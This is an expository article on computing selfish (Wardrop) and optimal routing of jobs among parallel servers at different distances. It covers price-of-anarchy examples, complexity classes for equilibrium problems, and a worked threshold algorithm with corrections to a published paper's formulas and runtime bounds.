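# Computing selfish and optimal routing among parallel servers, and when routing equilibria can be computed efficiently

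## The problem: splitting traffic among parallel servers

Selfish routing, a topic in game theory and algorithms, concerns users who share facilities that slow down as they fill up, and who each pick whichever is fastest for themselves. In the simplest version, a stream of jobs arrives and every job must go to one of several servers that all do the same work. The division of jobs that selfish users settle into usually differs from the division with the lowest average delay. An engineer can use the selfish division to predict what will happen if nobody controls the routing, and the best division to find out how much control could reduce the average delay.

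The subject began with drivers choosing among roads between two towns, and the same mathematics applies to data split among links. How fast a computer can find the two divisions depends on seemingly minor details of the set-up. Both are easy to compute with many small users and parallel servers, but no known algorithm can solve large instances of some closely related problems in a reasonable time.

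### The model

Jobs arrive at random at a total rate Λ, called the offered traffic, and are split among n servers. Each job goes to server i with routing probability p_i, regardless of the current queue lengths. (Joining the shortest queue is a different problem because it requires live information about every server.) Server i then carries a load x_i = p_i Λ, and its latency function ℓ_i gives the average delay as a function of that load.

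Mancuso, Castagno and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Allocation of Tasks and Price of Anarchy of Distributed Optimization*, use this model for computing tasks that can run anywhere from a machine close to the user to a distant data centre. Each server has a fixed travel delay d_i, there and back, and a capacity μ_i, the rate at which it can complete jobs. Even an empty server takes the travel delay plus one average service time, so ℓ_i(0) = d_i + 1/μ_i, and it is convenient to number the servers in order of this empty-server latency. Otherwise the model asks little of ℓ_i. It must increase with load, and it must be convex, which means that latency climbs faster and faster as load grows. The average latency over all traffic is

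U(p) = Σ_i p_i ℓ_i(p_i Λ),

where the probabilities are non-negative, add up to one and push no server past its capacity.

A queue's average delay is convex in its load and rises very steeply near capacity. In the simplest standard queue, with random arrivals and exponentially distributed service times, the average delay at load x is 1/(μ − x), where μ is the average service rate. If a server completes 10 jobs per second on average, the delay is 0.1 seconds when the server is nearly empty, 0.2 seconds at half load, 1 second at 9 jobs per second and 10 seconds at 9.9. Delay rises this way because of randomness. Jobs arrive in bunches, and idle time before a bunch arrives can't be used to process it. At low load, the server clears each bunch quickly. Near capacity, it has so little slack that the next bunch arrives before the backlog is cleared.

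### The equilibrium

In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), the British traffic researcher Wardrop asked how a flow of cars would spread over alternative roads with the same start and end. He took the journey time on a road to be b/(1 − q/c), where q is the flow and b and c are constants of the road. This has the same form as the queue's delay, so it also rises sharply as q approaches c. Under one of the two criteria he considered, journey times are equal on all the roads in use, and less than a lone vehicle would meet on any unused road. Wardrop thought this criterion "quite a likely one in practice", because traffic should settle into a state where no driver gains by switching.

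That state is now called a Wardrop equilibrium. In the notation for servers, there is a level τ such that

ℓ_i(x_i) = τ for every server in use, and ℓ_i(0) ≥ τ for every server not in use.

If one server in use were slower than another, some of its users would leave. The condition allows an unused server's latency to equal the level τ, which Wardrop's wording does not, but this difference doesn't matter. It does matter that each user is tiny, because a single user's move then changes no latency and the loads alone describe the equilibrium. When latencies are strictly increasing, only one level τ is possible, because a higher level would mean more load on every server in use, a lower level would mean less, and the loads must add up to Λ. As Λ grows, τ rises, and each server comes into use at its own activation threshold.

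### The social optimum

Wardrop's other criterion was to minimise the average journey time. The routing that does this is the social optimum. Since Λ is fixed, it also minimises the total delay Σ_i x_i ℓ_i(x_i), which Wardrop noted is also the average number of vehicles on the road.

Suppose a division is optimal, and move a sliver of load δ from server i to server j. Total delay on server j rises by about δ h_j(x_j), where

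h_j(x) = ℓ_j(x) + x ℓ_j'(x)

is the marginal latency, simply the derivative of x ℓ_j(x). Total delay on server i falls by about δ h_i(x_i). If h_i(x_i) were the larger of the two, the move would pay and the division could not have been optimal. So there is a level γ such that

h_i(x_i) = γ for every server in use, and ℓ_i(0) ≥ γ for every server not in use.

(On an empty server, marginal latency equals latency because there is no traffic to slow down.) This argument shows only that the optimum must satisfy the condition. The converse follows from convexity. When ℓ_i is increasing and convex, x ℓ_i(x) is also convex, so total delay is convex, and a division that no small change improves is optimal. Mancuso and colleagues derive the same condition with Lagrange multipliers, where γ is the multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one.

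The two terms of the marginal latency have a plain meaning. An extra job suffers ℓ_i(x) itself, and it inflicts x ℓ_i'(x) on the jobs already there. Selfish users respond to the delay they suffer and ignore the delay they inflict. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, make the relation exact, following work from the 1950s: the optimal routing is the equilibrium that would arise if users experienced h_i in place of ℓ_i. For the queue with a capacity of 10 jobs per second, the part that users ignore soon dominates:

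| Load (jobs per second) | Latency (seconds) | Marginal latency (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 1,000 |

At a load of 9, a newcomer spends one second in the system and costs everybody else nine.

### Pigou's example and the price of anarchy

The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. One unit of traffic is split between two links. One link has latency 1 at any load, and the other has latency x when it carries load x. As long as any users remain on the constant link, the variable link carries less than one unit and is faster, so users keep switching to it. At equilibrium, all the traffic is on the variable link and the average latency is 1.

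If a fraction x of the traffic uses the variable link and 1 − x uses the constant one, the total delay is (1 − x) + x². This is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4 and the marginal latencies, 1 and 2x, are equal. Compared with the equilibrium, half of the users now have latency 1/2 instead of 1, and the other half still have latency 1, so nobody is worse off. But this split would not last, because anyone on the constant link could halve their delay by switching.

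The price of anarchy is the average latency at equilibrium divided by the average latency at the optimum, here 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. If a game has several equilibria with different average latencies, the convention is to use the worst, but with tiny users all equilibria have the same average latency. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999 and Papadimitriou named it in 2001.

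Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio on any network whose latencies have the form ax + b. Steeper latencies can make the ratio larger. If the variable link has latency x^k instead of x, the total delay at equilibrium is still 1, but the optimum puts a load of (k + 1)^(−1/k) on that link and its total delay tends to zero as k grows, so the ratio has no upper bound in general. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that selfish routing never causes more total delay than the best routing of twice as much traffic. The examples above are extremes, however. In a hypothetical case with three roads, Wardrop judged the advantage of the minimum-average division "not very great".

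### Fast algorithms and real numbers

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of elementary steps it takes is at most a fixed polynomial, such as the square or the cube, of the length of its input in bits. A capacity of one million takes 20 bits to write down, and a fraction takes the bits of its numerator plus those of its denominator. An algorithm that tries every possible set of servers does not run in polynomial time, because each additional server doubles the number of sets. With 60 servers there are 2^60 sets, more than a billion billion.

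Routing adds a complication, because its answers are real numbers. In Pigou's example with x² on the variable link, the optimal load is 1/√3 = 0.57735…, which no computer can write out in full. The problem must therefore specify a tolerance ε, and any answer within ε of the exact value is acceptable. A tolerance of ε corresponds to about log₂(1/ε) binary digits. The usual standard allows running time to grow polynomially with the number of digits, but not with 1/ε. If it grew in proportion to 1/ε, each additional decimal digit would make the computation take ten times as long. Mancuso and colleagues therefore count their algorithm's steps in terms of both n and a target numerical resolution.

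One also has to specify whether the load or the latency must be accurate. For the queue with capacity 10, latency is 100 seconds at a load of 9.99 and 1,000 seconds at 9.999, so an error of 0.009 in the load changes the latency by 15 minutes.

### What "hard" means when a solution always exists

NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Hardly anyone in the field expects such an algorithm, but its impossibility, P ≠ NP, remains a conjecture, so hardness results in this area are conditional. The nearest recent progress is on an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026 (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

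NP-hardness is usually the wrong measure of how hard it is to find an equilibrium. A typical NP-hard problem is to decide whether a solution exists, such as a tour of given cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres. In many games a theorem guarantees an equilibrium, and the only task is to find it. If that task were NP-hard, one could translate any logical formula into a game so that any equilibrium of the game would reveal whether some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. When no assignment does, the equilibrium would be a short, checkable proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. Short proofs for every unsatisfiable formula would imply NP = co-NP, which most theorists disbelieve. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) traces this observation to a 1991 paper by Megiddo and Papadimitriou. The problem can be NP-hard if the equilibrium must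 also meet a further condition, such as a limit on everyone's delay, because such an equilibrium may not exist.

Theorists therefore sort problems with guaranteed solutions by the argument behind the guarantee. For PPAD, the argument concerns paths in a directed graph with 2^k nodes. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a small program computes the neighbours of any given node. One node is known to be the start of a path, and the task is to find another start or an end. The path from the known start must end, because the graph is finite and the path cannot loop back on itself. But following it can take on the order of 2^k steps, and nobody knows a general shortcut. PPAD contains every problem that translates into this one. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game is complete for PPAD, meaning it is in the class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

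PLS, which stands for polynomial local search, covers problems that can be solved by repeated improvement. Again there are up to 2^k candidates, each with a value and a manageable set of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate with no lower-valued neighbour. A solution always exists, because the candidate with the lowest value is one. Moving repeatedly to a lower-valued neighbour always reaches a solution, though it may take exponentially many steps. Finding an equilibrium fits this description in many games where each player picks a single option. These games have a potential function, a single number for the whole routing that falls whenever a player makes an improving switch, so a series of such switches must end at an equilibrium.

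Some problems have both guarantees. For example, if the players in such a game may randomise, an equilibrium is both a fixed point and a point where a smooth potential stops falling. A problem in both PPAD and PLS cannot be complete for either unless one class contains the other, which seems unlikely. In 2011 Daskalakis and Papadimitriou defined the class CLS (continuous local search) for these problems. The candidate solutions are the points of a cube. One continuous function gives each point a value, another proposes the next point, and the task is to find a point where moving to the next one lowers the value by no more than ε. They conjectured that CLS was strictly smaller than the overlap of PPAD and PLS, but Fearnley and colleagues proved that CLS = PPAD ∩ PLS.

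The proof uses gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step in the steepest downward direction. From any path puzzle and any local-search puzzle, Fearnley and colleagues build a smooth function on the unit square such that every point where gradient descent stops reveals a solution to at least one of the puzzles. The function contains tracks that follow the arrows of the path puzzle, some running downhill and some uphill. A downhill track meeting an uphill one creates a stopping point that would otherwise solve neither puzzle, so they hide it in a region where finding it requires solving the local-search puzzle. A fast algorithm for CLS would therefore quickly solve at least one of any such pair of puzzles. This is decent evidence that CLS is hard, and there is also cryptographic evidence. Routing provides natural examples. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026) proved in *The Complexity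 of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* that finding a randomised equilibrium among players who choose paths through a network is CLS-complete.

The gradient-descent problem is hard only when the tolerance is exponentially small, meaning that the answer must be accurate to many digits. For coarse tolerances, gradient descent itself finishes in polynomial time. Fearnley and colleagues note that the problem stays easy for convex functions even with many digits. On parallel servers, the optimal routing minimises total delay and the equilibrium routing minimises a potential, and both functions are convex.

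### Assumptions that can fail

This favorable result depends on several assumptions that often fail in real systems, including that each user controls a negligible share of the traffic. A dispatcher with a tenth of all the traffic would consider the delay its jobs cause one another, but not the delay they cause other users' jobs. If jobs are large and indivisible, loads change in jumps, and it may be impossible to make latencies exactly equal.

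We assume that there is only one kind of traffic, so everyone at a given server experiences the same delay and adds equally to it. This doesn't hold for trucks and cars on the same road. We also assume that the servers are parallel, meaning that each user picks one server and the load on it doesn't affect the others. Routes through a city can violate this, since two of them may share a bridge. Finally, we assume that whoever computes the routing knows the latency functions. An operator who has only a record of past delays has to estimate these functions, and must put a heavy load on a server to learn how it behaves under one.

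## Servers at different distances: the threshold algorithm

To compute either routing, an algorithm has to decide which servers to use and how much traffic to send to each. There are 2^n − 1 possible sets of n servers, but a fixed ranking that works at every level of traffic leaves only n sets to consider: the top server, the top two, and so on. Neither distance nor capacity alone gives this ranking, because a small machine nearby may answer a lone request sooner than a large one in a remote data centre, then become slower as soon as a queue forms.

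Mancuso, Castagno and colleagues use this ranking to compute both the optimum and the equilibrium. They called the method for the optimum Exact Probability Mapping (EPM) in their 2024 preprint. In the published version, *Optimal Allocation of Tasks to Networked Computing Facilities*, they renamed it MIND-IT (Minimum Delay Independent of Traffic and Service) and used that name for the equilibrium method too. The steps are the same in both versions.

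One of their examples has three servers, each a queue of the simplest standard kind. Two are close to the users, and the third, in the cloud, is faster but much further away.

| Server | Travel delay (ms) | Capacity (jobs per second) | Average service time (ms) | Empty-server latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 15 | 66.7 | 106.7 |
| 2 | 30 | 9 | 111.1 | 141.1 |
| 3 | 150 | 20 | 50.0 | 200.0 |

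The algorithm ranks servers by empty-server latency, ℓ_i(0) = d_i + 1/μ_i. Server 1 comes first although server 2 is nearer and server 3 has more capacity.

### Which servers are in use

Mancuso and colleagues derive the ranking from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which extend Lagrange multipliers to problems with inequality constraints. Each inequality gets a non-negative multiplier, which must be zero unless the inequality holds with equality. Let α_i be the multiplier for p_i ≥ 0, β_i the one for p_i Λ ≤ μ_i, and γ the one for the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative for each server to zero gives

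h_i(x_i) − α_i + Λβ_i = γ, with α_i p_i = 0 and β_i (x_i − μ_i) = 0.

In a queue, latency grows without bound near capacity, so an optimal routing never fills a server and every β_i is zero. (If latency stayed finite at capacity, a full server could have a marginal latency below γ, and the algorithm would have to cap its load at μ_i.) The optimality conditions therefore reduce to h_i(x_i) = γ on every server in use and ℓ_i(0) = γ + α_i ≥ γ on every idle one. Since marginal latency strictly increases with load, every server in use has ℓ_i(0) < γ.

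A server is therefore in use exactly when its empty-server latency is below γ. Since γ is the same for every server, a server is in use only if all the servers ranked above it are too.

We can derive the equilibrium without multipliers. By Wardrop's condition, every server in use has the same latency τ, and every idle server has latency at least τ. Since latency increases with load, a server in use would have latency below τ if it were empty. The servers are therefore ranked by empty-server latency, as in the optimal routing, but the threshold for using them is different.

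The steepness of a server's latency function plays no part in this, because the first small amount of traffic on an empty server delays nobody else. Steepness affects how much traffic the server should take after that.

Without travel delays, the servers are ranked by capacity, with the fastest first. Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, prove for this case that the servers in use are always the first few in the ranking, even when the traffic belongs to several large players. When distances differ, ranking by capacity can be badly wrong. In the example, it would put the cloud server first, although that server should be the last to receive traffic.

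### From a level to a threshold

If every server in use has latency t, a server with ℓ_i(0) ≥ t carries no traffic, and any other server carries ℓ_i^{-1}(t), the load at which its latency is t. The sum of these loads is F(t). For the optimum, the same construction with marginal latencies h_i gives a total G(t), in which server i contributes h_i^{-1}(t) when t > ℓ_i(0) and nothing otherwise.

Mancuso and colleagues compare their method to water-filling, a standard technique in communications engineering. The servers are like a row of tanks with floors at heights ℓ_1(0), ℓ_2(0) and so on, joined by pipes so that the water in them stands at a common level. The total amount of water is the offered traffic Λ. The lowest tank starts to fill first, and each of the others starts when the rising water reaches its floor. No tank loses water as more is added, so as traffic grows, no server's load falls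 and every server in use stays in use.

The activation threshold of server j is the amount of water when the level reaches its floor. At that moment the common level is ℓ_j(0), server j is still empty, and only the servers ranked above it carry traffic. Hence

- for the equilibrium, Λ_j = Σ_{i<j} ℓ_i^{-1}(ℓ_j(0));
- for the optimum, Λ_j = Σ_{i<j} h_i^{-1}(ℓ_j(0)).

In both cases the threshold of server 1 is zero, as some server must take the first job.

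The simple queue has ℓ_i(x) = d_i + 1/(μ_i − x) and h_i(x) = d_i + μ_i/(μ_i − x)², and both can be inverted by hand:

ℓ_i^{-1}(t) = μ_i − 1/(t − d_i) and h_i^{-1}(t) = μ_i − √(μ_i/(t − d_i)).

With times in seconds, server 2 in the example has an empty-server latency of 0.1411. At equilibrium it comes into use when server 1 is that slow, at a load of 15 − 1/(0.1411 − 0.040) = 5.11 jobs per second. Server 3 has an empty-server latency of 0.2. Server 1 reaches this latency at a load of 8.75 and server 2 at 3.12, so the threshold of server 3 is 11.87. The same calculation with marginal latencies gives the thresholds for the optimum:

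| Server | Equilibrium threshold (jobs per second) | Optimum threshold (jobs per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.11 | 2.82 |
| 3 | 11.87 | 7.04 |

Both versions of the paper misprint the equilibrium formula as Σ_{i<j} ℓ_j^{-1}(ℓ_i(0)), with i and j swapped in the summand. An implementation should use Σ_{i<j} ℓ_i^{-1}(ℓ_j(0)). For server 2, the printed form requires the load at which its latency equals server 1's empty-server latency, 106.7 ms. No such load exists, because server 2 takes 141.1 ms even when empty. Substituting the numbers anyway gives 9 − 1/(0.1067 − 0.030) = −4.04 jobs per second. For server 3 the result is about 176 jobs per second, although the three servers together can handle only 44. The printed form fails whenever the empty-server latencies differ, because it requires a server to have a latency below its minimum.

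The mistake is only a misprint. Just before the formula, Mancuso and colleagues correctly state that the equilibrium level equals ℓ_j(0) when server j comes into use, and their formula for the optimum has the indices in the right order. The last step of the equilibrium algorithm has a similar slip. It computes probabilities for all the servers in use at the optimum instead of only those in use at equilibrium. With 10 jobs per second in the example, this would assign server 3 a load of about −16.

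### The four steps

Once the thresholds are known, the rest of the algorithm for the optimum takes as input the ranked list of servers and the offered traffic Λ, which must be below the total capacity.

1. Compute the activation threshold of every server.
2. Find the last server j whose threshold is below Λ. Servers 1 to j will be in use.
3. Set the probabilities of all the other servers to zero, and find the level γ at which h_1^{-1}(γ) + … + h_j^{-1}(γ) = Λ.
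4. Give each server i in use the probability p_i = h_i^{-1}(γ)/Λ.

The equilibrium version uses the equilibrium thresholds, replaces every h_i by ℓ_i, and finds τ instead of γ.

Suppose that 10 jobs per second arrive in the example. The equilibrium thresholds are 0, 5.11 and 11.87, and 10 lies between the last two, so servers 1 and 2 are in use. The level τ must lie between the empty-server latencies of servers 2 and 3, which are 141.1 and 200 ms. Step 3 can find τ by bisection, which tests the midpoint of the interval and keeps the half that must contain the answer. At the first midpoint, 170.6 ms, the two servers would carry only 9.23 jobs per second, so τ is higher. At the next, 185.3 ms, they would carry 10.68, so τ is lower. At 177.9 ms they would carry 9.99, and further halvings lead to τ = 178.0 ms. Step 4 then gives loads of 7.76 and 2.24 jobs per second.

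The proof that this works uses the totals F and G. Take the optimum. The threshold of server j is G(ℓ_j(0)), since servers ranked j or below contribute nothing at that level. If j is the last server with a threshold below Λ, then

G(ℓ_j(0)) < Λ ≤ G(ℓ_{j+1}(0)).

G is continuous and increasing, so the level at which G equals Λ lies above ℓ_j(0) and no higher than ℓ_{j+1}(0). (If j is the last server, there is no upper limit.) Between these two levels, exactly the first j servers contribute to G, so solving the equation in step 3 gives the correct γ. The resulting loads are positive and add up to Λ. Every server in use has marginal latency γ, and every idle server has an empty-server latency of at least γ. Because total delay is convex, any routing that satisfies these optimality conditions is optimal. For the equilibrium, the same argument with F yields a routing that meets Wardrop's condition,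 which is the definition of equilibrium.

Mancuso and colleagues call the algorithms exact, which in general means up to the precision of the numerical inversions, and they show that the running time is polynomial. Step 3 could also search for the level directly, without thresholds, by letting each server contribute nothing until the level passes its floor. But the thresholds don't depend on Λ, so an operator whose traffic varies over the day can compute them once and know in advance how much traffic it takes before each server is needed.

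### How new is the method?

The published paper describes its analysis as the first to account for the delay in reaching the servers, and as the solution to a problem "open for many years". This is too strong if it refers to computation. Patriksson's *A survey on the continuous nonlinear resource allocation problem* (2006) covers the general problem of dividing a fixed amount among several uses to minimise a sum of convex functions, one for each use. The total delay x ℓ_i(x) on a server is such a function, and it remains convex when a travel delay adds d_i x.

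The most common methods in the survey search for a single multiplier, as step 3 does. Patriksson also quotes a 1988 book by Ibaraki and Katoh, who had already noticed that researchers kept proposing similar algorithms, perhaps because they are simple and have so many applications. The optimality condition is called Gibbs' Lemma, after Willard Gibbs's work on thermodynamics in the 1870s. Patriksson finds it even earlier, in an 1854 book by Hermann Heinrich Gossen on how to get the most pleasure out of limited time. Gossen's answer was to divide the time so that every pleasure is equally intense when one stops.

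Mancuso and colleagues make a narrower contribution. They apply this approach to queues at different distances, give explicit thresholds for selfish and optimal routing, and compare the two.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

Both versions of the paper state that the equilibrium is unique because the average latency U is strictly convex, and cite Bell and Stidham (1983), *Individual versus Social Optimization in the Allocation of Customers to Alternative Servers*. The equilibrium is unique, but the convexity of U shows only that the optimum is unique, and the equilibrium is generally a different routing.

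If the latencies are strictly increasing, there is at most one equilibrium, because only one level τ can make the loads add up to Λ, and that level determines the load on every server. If the latencies are also continuous and grow without bound near capacity, an equilibrium exists, because the total load F(τ) rises continuously from zero towards the total capacity and must pass through Λ.

One can also reach this result through convexity, but of another function. Patriksson recounts that in the mid-1950s Beckmann and colleagues turned the equilibrium into a minimisation problem, in which the quantity to be minimised is

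Φ(x) = Σ_i ∫_0^{x_i} ℓ_i(s) ds.

Φ is the potential function for traffic made up of many tiny users. Its derivative with respect to x_i is ℓ_i(x_i), so the KKT conditions for minimising Φ are the same as Wardrop's condition. The corresponding derivative of total delay is h_i(x_i). Φ is strictly convex whenever the latencies are strictly increasing, even if they are not convex themselves.

The distinction matters if latency rises quickly at first and then levels off. Take two identical servers with latency 2 − 1/(1 + x)³ and 10 units of traffic. At the only equilibrium, each server carries 5 units. The average latency is not convex here, and the optimum puts about 0.5 units on one server, which stays fast, and 9.5 on the other, which is hardly slower than it would be with 5. Swapping the servers gives a second optimum. The equilibrium algorithm would still be correct for these servers, but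 the algorithm for the optimum would not, because h_i rises and then falls, so two loads may have the same marginal latency.

### The optimum uses each server sooner

In the example, the optimum brings in servers 2 and 3 at lower traffic than the equilibrium does. The order is the same for any convex, increasing latencies, and the formulas for the thresholds give a quick proof. On a server that carries traffic, marginal latency is higher than latency. It therefore reaches any given level at a smaller load, so

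h_i^{-1}(t) < ℓ_i^{-1}(t) whenever t > ℓ_i(0).

Setting t = ℓ_j(0) and summing over the servers ranked above j gives the optimum threshold of server j on the left and its equilibrium threshold on the right. So the optimum threshold is never larger than the equilibrium threshold. They are equal only if every term is zero, which happens when server j has the same empty-server latency as server 1 and both come into use with the first job.

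Mancuso and colleagues give a longer proof. They first show that γ is greater than τ at any positive traffic. At the optimum, γ is greater than the latency of every server in use. If the two routings differ, some server must carry more traffic at the optimum than at equilibrium, so its latency is above τ, and γ is higher still. If the two routings coincide, every server in use has latency τ, so γ is again greater than τ. Both levels rise with traffic, so γ reaches the floor of server j at a lower traffic than τ does.

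It follows that selfish users never use a server that the optimum leaves idle. Kishor and Niyogi prove the same for several large players and queues without travel delays. But selfish users can leave idle a server that the optimum uses, because they have no reason to try a slower empty server until server 1 is busy enough to be just as slow.

The gap between the thresholds can be large. The preprint's second example has three servers near the users, with travel delays of 10, 12 and 20 ms and capacities of 300, 100 and 200 jobs per second. The optimum starts using server 2 when traffic reaches 142 jobs per second and server 3 at 171, while selfish users use only server 1 until traffic reaches 217. Mancuso and colleagues also report that the optimum uses all three servers before the equilibrium uses the second, which agrees with the corrected formula and not with the printed one. They attribute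 this to server 2 saturating quickly. That explanation is doubtful, since at the optimum server 2 carries only 12 of its possible 100 jobs per second when server 3 comes into use. A likelier reason is that servers 2 and 3 have nearly the same latency when empty, 22 and 25 ms, so the optimum starts using them at almost the same traffic level. Server 1 is so large that its latency stays below 22 ms until it is more than 70 percent full, but its users cause one another substantial delay long before that.

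### The example at ten jobs per second

At Λ = 10, the first example is in the range where the optimum uses all three servers and the equilibrium only two. For the optimum, step 3 gives γ = 213.8 ms. The two routings compare as follows, with times in milliseconds:

| Server | Equilibrium load | Latency | Marginal latency | Optimal load | Latency | Marginal latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.76 | 178.0 | 325.8 | 5.71 | 147.6 | 213.8 |
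| 2 | 2.24 | 178.0 | 227.2 | 2.00 | 172.9 | 213.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 2.29 | 206.5 | 213.8 |

The average latency is 178.0 ms at equilibrium and 166.2 ms at the optimum, so selfish routing costs about 7 percent.

The marginal latencies show why the equilibrium is slower on average than the optimum. If one job at equilibrium moved from server 1 to the empty server 3, it would take 200 ms instead of 178, so no user chooses to do this. But the users who stayed on server 1 would save a total of about 148 ms. At the optimum, no further move of this kind would reduce the total latency. Almost a quarter of the jobs then go to the cloud, where they take 206.5 ms, and this is 28 ms longer than at equilibrium, while all the other jobs are faster. So some users are worse off at the optimum, unlike in Pigou's example, although an operator who assigns each job at random spreads the extra delay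 evenly over everyone.

Optimising without the travel delays can give a higher average latency than selfish routing. Suppose an operator minimises average latency at Λ = 10 but sets all the travel delays to zero in the calculation. The computed routing sends 6.60 jobs per second to the cloud, 3.39 to server 1 and almost none to server 2. With the real travel delays, this routing has an average latency of 191 ms, compared with 178 ms when selfish users take the delays into account. Mancuso and colleagues also report large errors when they leave out the delays for these three servers.

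Distance also complicates an older result about which servers selfish users overload. Bell and Stidham studied servers that differ in speed but not in distance, with the same relative variability in service times. They proved that selfish users overload the servers with the shortest service times or, if waiting costs differ between servers, those with the lowest waiting cost per service. When distances and waiting costs are equal, these are also the servers that are best when empty. In the example at Λ = 10, selfish users overload the two servers that are best when empty. At 40 jobs per second, however, they overload the cloud server, which is the worst of the three when empty, and underload server 2. The loads on servers 1, 2 and 3 are then 13.73, 7.75 and 18.52 at equilibrium, and 13.64, 7.95 and 18.42 at the optimum. At such loads the queues cause most of the delay, so the travel delays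 matter less, and the overloaded servers are the two with the shortest service times, as in Bell and Stidham's result.

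## How many steps and how many digits the computation needs

With three servers, the threshold algorithm takes a few minutes on a pocket calculator, but an operator with thousands of servers and traffic that changes all day needs to know how fast the work grows. Mancuso and colleagues give a bound of O(n² + n log r) steps for both the optimum and the equilibrium, meaning at most some constant times n² + n log r, where r is the target numerical resolution. Log r counts digits only if r is the number of distinguishable values. For example, to find a latency between zero and one second to the nearest nanosecond, r is a billion, and bisection needs log₂ r ≈ 30 halvings.

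### Recounting the published bound

Nearly all the work consists of inversions, which find the load at which a server's latency or marginal latency takes a given value. The threshold of server j is a sum of j − 1 such loads, so computing all n thresholds takes n(n − 1)/2 inversions, or 499,500 for 1,000 servers. Mancuso and colleagues count this as n² steps. They then allow n log r steps for finding the level, and log r steps for each of the n routing probabilities, because each probability takes one inversion. An inversion therefore counts as one step when they compute thresholds but log r steps when they compute routing probabilities.

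Counting each inversion as one step is fair if the inverse has a formula, as it does for the simple queue, and the published bound then holds. But the algorithm is meant for any increasing, convex latency function, and Mancuso and colleagues recommend bisection where no formula exists. Computing the thresholds alone then takes O(n² log r) steps. With 1,000 servers and 30 halvings per inversion, this is about 15 million evaluations of a latency function instead of half a million.

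The search for the level also takes longer without formulas. The algorithm tries about log r candidate levels, and each trial needs up to n inversions to find the total load. The search therefore takes n log r steps with a formula and n log² r without one. Without formulas, the whole algorithm takes O(n² log r + n log² r) steps, which is still polynomial, so the theorem that it runs in polynomial time still holds.

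For simple queues, finding the level generally takes O(n log r) steps, because the search tries about log r levels and must add as many as n terms at each one. Mancuso and colleagues state that it takes only O(log r) steps, because one can invert the whole sum directly. However, a formula gives the level without a search only when all the servers in use have the same travel delay d, so that every term contains the same factor, 1/(τ − d) or 1/√(γ − d). The error does not affect their overall bound, which they leave at O(n² + n log r) for simple queues too.

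### Two ways to save work

For a single value of Λ, only a few thresholds need to be computed. Thresholds never decrease down the ranking, so a binary search can find the last one below Λ. With 1,000 servers, this takes about 10 thresholds and fewer than 10,000 inversions, compared with 499,500 inversions to compute every threshold.

The second method is the direct search for the level, in which each server counts as empty until the level passes ℓ_i(0). It does not even need the servers in order, but it does need an interval to start from. The lower end can be the smallest empty-server latency. For the upper end, take any routing that can carry the traffic, such as one with loads proportional to capacity, and use its highest latency. At that level every server could carry at least the load it has in this routing, so the total is at least Λ. (For the optimum, use the highest marginal latency.)

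In the three-server example with 10 jobs per second, the starting interval for τ runs from 106.7 to 214.7 ms, and 17 halvings reduce it to less than a microsecond. Each halving requires three inversions.

If there is no formula for the inverses, this method runs one bisection inside another and needs about n log² r evaluations in total. The inner bisection must be more accurate than the outer one because the errors of n inversions can add up. With 1,000 servers, an inner tolerance 1,000 times smaller is enough, which adds 10 halvings per inversion.

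The table compares the methods for 1,000 servers, with 30 halvings for the level and, where there is no formula, 30 for each inversion.

| Method | Inversions | Number for 1,000 servers | Latency evaluations without a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thresholds, then the level | n²/2 + n log r | 530,000 | 16 million |
| Binary search among thresholds, then the level | n log n + n log r | 40,000 | 1.2 million |
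| Bisection on the level only | n log r | 30,000 | 0.9 million |

Computing every threshold still makes sense when traffic varies, but it is the slowest of the three methods for a single routing. Both shortcuts are decades old. The earliest algorithm in Patriksson's survey that goes through the thresholds in order dates from 1958, when Charnes and Cooper applied it to the search for hidden objects. Srikantan used bisection without thresholds in 1963 to decide how many people to sample from each part of a population.

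### What "exact" can mean

Irrational answers turn up even in the three-server example. With 10 jobs per second, servers 1 and 2 are in use, and their loads add up to 10 when

1/(τ − 0.04) + 1/(τ − 0.03) = 14.

This equation reduces to a quadratic, and its solution is τ = 0.035 + (1 + √1.0049)/14 seconds. The square root is irrational, so τ = 0.17803… is too. If k servers with different travel delays are in use, the equation has degree k, and there is no general formula using roots for equations of degree five or higher. The algorithm can therefore compute τ only to a chosen precision.

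Researchers in this field usually seek loads within ε of the true ones, as Vidal, Gribel and Jaillet (2017) do in *Separable Convex Optimization with Nested Lower and Upper Constraints*. Whether accurate loads give accurate latencies depends on how busy the servers are.

A small error in the level τ causes only a small error in the load computed from it. On a simple queue, the load is x = μ − 1/(τ − d), and its derivative with respect to τ is (μ − x)², which is at most μ². An error δ in the level therefore changes the load by at most μ²δ. For server 1, which has a capacity of 15 jobs per second, an error of one microsecond in τ changes the load by at most 0.000225 jobs per second.

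Computing the latency from the load is unreliable near capacity, as with the queue that handles 10 jobs per second, because an error ε in the load changes the latency by about ε/(μ − x)². For server 1, an error of 0.001 jobs per second changes the latency by 0.02 ms at its equilibrium load of 7.76, and by about ten seconds at a load of 14.99. Near capacity, it is therefore better to search for the level, derive the loads from it, and store the spare capacity μ − x instead of a rounded x.

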